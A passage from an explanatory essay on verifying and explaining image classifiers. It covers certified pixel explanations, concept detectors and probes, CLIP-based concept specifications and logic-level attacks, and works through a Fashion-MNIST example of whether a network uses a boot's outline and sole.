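*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) deals with part of this problem by also calculating how small an explanation could be. Any pixel that can change the label by itself must be in every explanation. If two pixels can change it together, every explanation must contain at least one of them. (In the four-pixel boot, the heel and the empty space are such a pair.) After an hour per image, the explanations for Fashion-MNIST were on average at most 1.19 times the smallest possible size. These results are for the 100 images on which the network was least confident. The free pixels could take any value, so the explanation sizes would not carry over to an ε-ball.

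Newer algorithms have mainly reduced the time needed. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the time on MNIST by 90% by testing pixels in batches. They also found that the size of an explanation helps to detect wrong predictions and images unlike the training data, so a study of boots should report misclassified boots separately.

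De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, which first appeared in December 2025, go further with an algorithm called FaVeX. It makes three changes:

- It reuses the case splits from one query as the starting point for the next.
- It looks for a counterexample close to the most promising image from the previous query.
- It stops testing batches once a single pixel has failed, since long runs of irrelevant pixels are then rare.

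On small networks, FaVeX was up to 13 and 16 times as fast as batch testing alone for traffic signs, and about three times as fast for MNIST, which is more like Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, it took 21 seconds per image instead of 65 on one network, and 48 instead of 146 on another. The explanations averaged 71 pixels on the first network, at ε = 0.1, and 83 pixels on the second, at ε = 0.2.

Explanations are still hard to compute for large networks. On a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, the usual definition gave explanations of 452 pixels after nearly four hours per MNIST image. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel was included only because the verifier timed out. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a definition in which undecided pixels stay free to vary while the algorithm tests the rest, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The new explanations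 were about as large, at 457 pixels, but took 74 minutes. The verifier found counterexamples for 207 of those pixels, which are the only ones shown to matter to the label. These figures are averages over three images.

All these sizes are averages over mixed test images. They don't show whether boots need fewer pixels than shirts.

### Reading the results for a hundred boots

Both methods can be applied to one class at a time. A reasonable design would compare a hundred certified boots with a hundred sneakers and a hundred bags. For the explanations, ε should be a fixed multiple of each image's critical ε, such as 1.5, as in the four-pixel example. If ε were the same for all images, the more robust classes would tend to have smaller explanations, so explanation size would add little information beyond critical ε.

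A score should replace judging by eye. One option is to mark a band extending two pixels on either side of each silhouette's edge, then calculate what share of the gradient map and of the fixed pixels falls inside it. If the band covers 30% of the frame and contains 30% of the fixed pixels, the network relies on the outline no more than on the rest of the image. A share of 70% would indicate clearly greater reliance on the outline.

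Having the fixed pixels all lie on the object is not enough, because the average-brightness classifier can produce that result too. The earlier bag image, with an average of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.4, could show a bag of brightness 0.8 filling three quarters of a black frame. Only darkening can change the label, and the background is already black, so all 196 background pixels can be free. At ε = 0.3, up to 522 of the bag's 588 pixels can be free too, which leaves an explanation of 66 pixels, all on the bag.

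Changing the order of the pixels helps identify this classifier. Any 66 pixels of the bag would serve as an explanation, so the explanation always has the same size but can be anywhere on the bag. If a network depends on the outline, its explanations should keep including pixels at the edge and just outside it, where extra brightness would change the silhouette.

Several patterns would support the claim that the network uses a boot's outline:

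- Fixed pixels gather on both sides of the edge for most boots, in several different orders.
- Most pixels inside the boot, where the texture is, can be free.
- When sneaker is the only rival, the fixed pixels gather around the ankle.
- The same few neurons appear in the proofs for most boots but rarely in those for sneakers, and their gradient maps follow the edge.

Other patterns would count against it. If a boot's proof still works after someone disconnects every neuron in the last hidden layer, the constant b alone is enough, and "boot" is the network's default answer. ProFIt always returns at least one neuron, so this needs a separate check, which only requires reading b for each rival class. Gradient maps that are equally strong across the whole frame would suggest that the network relies on brightness. If explanations stay empty even at an ε large enough to redraw the boot as something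 else, the network is excessively invariant.

Using parts of the image instead of single pixels would make the results much easier to interpret. Bassan and Katz group neighbouring pixels into bundles and fix or free each bundle as a whole. None of their bundle experiments reached the one-hour time limit, though the explanations covered more pixels. For boots, someone could draw six bundles by hand: the edge of the shaft, the edge of the heel, the edge of the toe, the sole, the interior and the remaining background. Each edge bundle should include pixels on both sides of the outline.

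Six bundles have only 64 combinations, so a verifier can test them all and find every minimal explanation, regardless of the order in which it tests the bundles. If, for most boots, every minimal explanation includes the edge of the shaft, their label depends on that region at the chosen ε. If some explanations include the edge and others contain only the interior, the network can reach the label in more than one way, and the edge is not essential.

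A network that relies on a fixed-position template could also give a consistent result for the shaft. Shifting each boot by two pixels and repeating the analysis would help show whether the network does this. If it recognises the shaft wherever it appears, the label should stay the same and the pixels held fixed in the analysis should move with the boot. If it relies on a template, the label may change, or those pixels may stay where the shaft used to be.

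## Testing a named concept directly

Even with hand-drawn bundles, someone still has to look at the fixed pixels and judge whether the network is using a shaft. Researchers can avoid this judgement by including the concept in the property they verify. They add a detector, a small model that scores each image for a concept such as "has a sole", and use the verifier to check this score and the network's label together.

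### A detector for a bending road

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tests a named concept directly in a driving network developed by Audi, which takes camera images and outputs the next point for the car to head towards. The researchers wanted to prove that the network never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write a formula that defines a bending road in terms of pixels, so they trained a small classifier to recognise one from the activations of a layer near the output. The verifier searched for activations that the classifier labels "bends right" and that make the driving network steer far left. The classifier and the rest of the driving network both take that layer's activations as input, so the verifier could leave out all the earlier layers.

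The proof succeeded, but only for activations within the range seen in the training data, which came from one stretch of a German motorway. The car therefore needs a monitor that raises a warning when activations leave that range. The verifier could not prove the stricter claim that the network never steers straight ahead in a right-hand bend. The detector itself did little better than chance at detecting vehicles in the next lane. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the late layers had discarded information about those vehicles because the output did not depend on it.

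The proof also assumes that the detector is right about every image. If the detector can make mistakes, Cheng and colleagues offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images that show the concept but that the detector misses. For rare concepts, this probability can be high even when the detector misses many of the images that show the concept. If 6% of images show a handle and the detector misses half of them, the guarantee is 97%, although the proof covers only half of the images that show a handle.

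*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a separate network to detect the concept, such as one trained to recognise stop signs from pixels. This detector does not depend on what the tested network encodes, but the verifier has to analyse both networks.

### Wheels before ears

Training a detector requires labelled images for every concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts images and text into lists of 512 numbers, called embeddings, and its training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To represent "metallic", they averaged the embeddings of dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". An image's score for the concept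 is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that average.

Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. One gives the network's predicted class, and the other compares the scores of two concepts. Users can combine them with "and", "or" and "not", for example:

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears.

The test requires every image that the network labels "truck" to score higher for wheels than for ears. A violation would suggest that the network can assign the label for the wrong reasons.

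The researchers tested a ResNet18 network on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with human labels for 18 attributes. They treated an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images in that class had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 comparisons for trucks and 522 across all ten classes. The researchers tried to prove only the comparisons that held for more than 95% of training images.

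ResNet18's embeddings differ from CLIP's, so the researchers fitted a linear map from the first to the second. The map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings on test images. ResNet18's final layer is also linear, and the length of an image's embedding cancels out when two of its cosines are compared. The specification therefore reduces to linear inequalities, which a solver checked within seconds.

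This speed comes from verifying only the final layer. The solver searched a box of embeddings instead of an ε-ball of images. The box was bounded by the smallest and largest value of each coordinate among images that the network had labelled "truck". Mangal and colleagues conclude that the specifications hold only in small regions. Splitting the trucks into 11 smaller boxes reduced the violations, and different boxes satisfied different specifications. Two of these boxes had no violations, but each contained only a single point. When the researchers used CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample to every specification they checked.

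Some of these violations may come from the boxes. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for wheels and one for ears, and three trucks have the values (0.3, 0.1), (0.5, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.7). The wheel value is 0.2 higher than the ear value in all three. But the box around them also contains (0.3, 0.7), where the ear value is 0.4 higher. If the final layer labels that point "truck", the specification fails, even if no photograph could produce that point. Cheng and colleagues addressed a similar problem by also recording the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. Here the difference is 0.2 for all three trucks, so adding that limit would make the proof succeed.

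A successful proof can also show nothing about how the network chooses its label. If wheels score higher than ears everywhere in the box, the specification holds whatever the final layer does. Researchers can test for this by removing the condition "predict(truck)" and checking whether the solver still finds a proof.

Verifying only the final layer also leaves out the earlier layers, where most adversarial errors seem to arise. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) attacked a ResNet18 trained on the same photographs. Pixel changes of up to 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero, and the researchers attributed 93% of the errors to these earlier layers.

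### Attacking the rule instead of the label

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose searching for images that break a rule such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". To read the concepts from a trained network, they attach a linear classifier, or probe, to a hidden layer and train the probe on labelled examples without changing the network. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) explains that a probe's ability to separate examples of a concept from unrelated images is usually taken as evidence that the network has learned the concept. Each probe can use a different layer, which helps when a simple feature such as colour is easier to read early in the network.

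An attack needs a number to minimise, so Dankworth and Schwalbe use fuzzy logic, which gives statements truth values between 0 and 1. One version uses the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or" and 1 − a for "not". If an image scores 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.3 for stop sign, the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" has a truth value of max(1 − min(0.9, 0.8), 0.3) = 0.3. The attack changes pixels to lower this value towards zero.

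They argue that adding concepts shrinks the search space. An ordinary attack succeeds whenever the stop-sign label disappears, whereas an attack on the rule succeeds only if the network also still detects red and an octagon. The set of successful outputs can therefore only stay the same or shrink, but this doesn't make a counterexample easier to find, because the attack still has to search the same ε-ball and fewer images in it may qualify. A verifier could benefit more, since it can discard any activations on the wrong side of a probe's boundary. The worst case is still as hard as before, because ordinary robustness is a rule with no concepts.

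The reverse rule, "not octagonal implies not stop sign", can reveal failures that ordinary attacks miss. A counterexample is an altered image that the classifier still labels "stop sign" but in which the probe no longer detects an octagon. If the pixel changes are invisible, though, the sign is still an octagon, so the counterexample may only show that the probe is fragile. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic connecting them to the label.

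Their position paper contains no experiments, so it leaves open whether the search gets faster in practice, whether training on the counterexamples helps, and whether such training would make the probes stop working. A follow-up with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on image classifiers and a code-processing task. Retraining on rule-breaking examples improved robustness about as much as ordinary adversarial retraining and was better at removing semantic biases. These results are encouraging for training, but an attack that finds no rule-breaking example does not prove that none exists.

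### Erasing concepts and switching them

A rule can hold even if the label does not depend on the concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tests dependence by erasing concepts from an image's embedding. A concept is erased by changing the embedding until the concept's score is zero. The tests search for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the label when all other concepts are erased, and for minimal sets whose erasure changes the label. These explanations are similar to the pixel explanations, but use named concepts instead of pixels.

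There can be hundreds of remaining concepts, and checking one set properly would mean trying every combination of them. The researchers assume that restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original label, which would make a single run of the final layer enough. Their experiments support this assumption but do not prove it, so their explanations are weaker than certificates.

For some photographs, "harbour" alone was enough for the label "ship", and "forest" alone was enough for "deer". Both concepts describe the background, so a network could label such images correctly with little use of the object's shape. Other explanations included unrelated concepts, such as "sausage" in "boat, sausage, wreck and sea" for ships. Canizales and colleagues note that one architecture relied on irrelevant concepts more often, which may be due to poor maps between embeddings rather than the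 network itself.

Another approach is to build the concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model computes scores for named concepts, then chooses a label from those scores. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with standard classifiers, using an image generator that could switch individual concepts on or off. On bird photographs, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than the standard classifier at every perturbation strength, but only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the RIVAL10 dataset, both models almost always kept their labels.

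Zhang and colleagues also calculate how many concepts can switch without changing the label. Their guarantee holds with high probability and applies to a version of the classifier that averages over random switches. A large number is not necessarily a good sign about what the network has learned, because if switching any one concept leaves the label unchanged, no single concept is essential to the label.

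### When the detector responds to something else

Every result that relies on a detector is about whatever raises the detector's score, which may not be the named concept. If a wheel detector responds to roads, a proof about "wheels" can be mathematically correct without showing anything about wheels. Mangal and colleagues accept this limit and describe their verification as sound only relative to the concept map.

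Detectors do fail in practice. Hu and colleagues found that ResNet18's embeddings, read through CLIP, represented text on trucks poorly, even though text was one of the relevant attributes. Their attack also disrupted most of the relevant comparisons for trucks, including "wheels > tail", though "rectangular > horns" survived. CLIP itself had a robust accuracy of only 14.8% under changes in brightness.

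Looking at the images that activate a detector most strongly is not enough to confirm what it detects. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ResNet-18 neuron whose top images suggested two concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". In tests of both concepts, the activation rate was 0.98 for the coat but only 0.26 for the beards.

### Soles and handles in Fashion-MNIST

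Fashion-MNIST has no labels for parts of an item, so people would have to add them. "Has a handle" is a convenient concept because some bags have a visible handle and others, such as clutches, do not. Two people could each label 1,000 training bags as "handle", "no handle" or "unclear". At five seconds per image, this would take less than three hours of work in total. A probe trained only on bags can't succeed by distinguishing bags from clothes. Testing the probe on a few hundred labelled test bags would then show how often it is wrong.

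"Has a sole" is harder to test because nearly all footwear in the dataset has a sole and nothing else does. A probe could succeed just by using how much of the frame an item fills to distinguish footwear from other items. The training images should therefore include shoes with the sole painted out and other items with a sole added, all with the same average brightness as before editing.

Let h be the list of outputs from the last hidden layer. The probe's score is s = v·h + b, where v is a list of weights and b a constant, and a positive score means "sole". This is a weighted sum, just like a logit, so a verifier can treat it as an eleventh output. For an image that already has a class certificate, some rules add more than others:

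| Rule | Counterexample in the ε-ball | What remains to prove for a certified image |
|---|---|---|
| Handle implies bag | The handle score is positive, but another class ranks first | Nothing for a certified bag |
| Ankle boot implies sole | "Ankle boot" ranks first, but the sole score is zero or negative | The sole score stays positive for a certified boot |

The first rule adds nothing because the classifier already labels every image in a certified bag's ball as a bag. The second rule requires a new proof, but a probe that always outputs "sole" would pass. The verifier should therefore also check images of boots with the sole painted out, where the probe's score should stay negative throughout the ball. "Bag implies handle" would be a poor rule because a clutch is a bag without a handle.

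Passing the sole rule would show that the network registers something that tracks the sole, but not that the label depends on it. To test dependence, someone can remove just enough of v from h to bring the sole score to zero. If c is the list of output weights for boot minus those for a rival class, this reduces the boot's lead over the rival by

s(c·v)/‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared weights in v. The TensorFlow boot leads bag by 14.5 logits. If s were 3, c·v were 2 and ‖v‖² were 1, erasing the sole would reduce that lead by 6, to 8.5. The reduction in its lead over sneaker should be close to zero, because sneakers have soles too. A large reduction there would suggest that the probe is responding to something else, such as the shaft.

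Erasure can produce activations that no image would cause, including negative values that a ReLU neuron cannot output. The result therefore needs checking against a picture of the same boot with its sole painted out. If the boot's lead over bag falls by a similar amount, the two tests support each other. A class certificate for this boot would then come with evidence that the network detects the sole throughout the ball and that the sole accounts for a measurable share of that lead.
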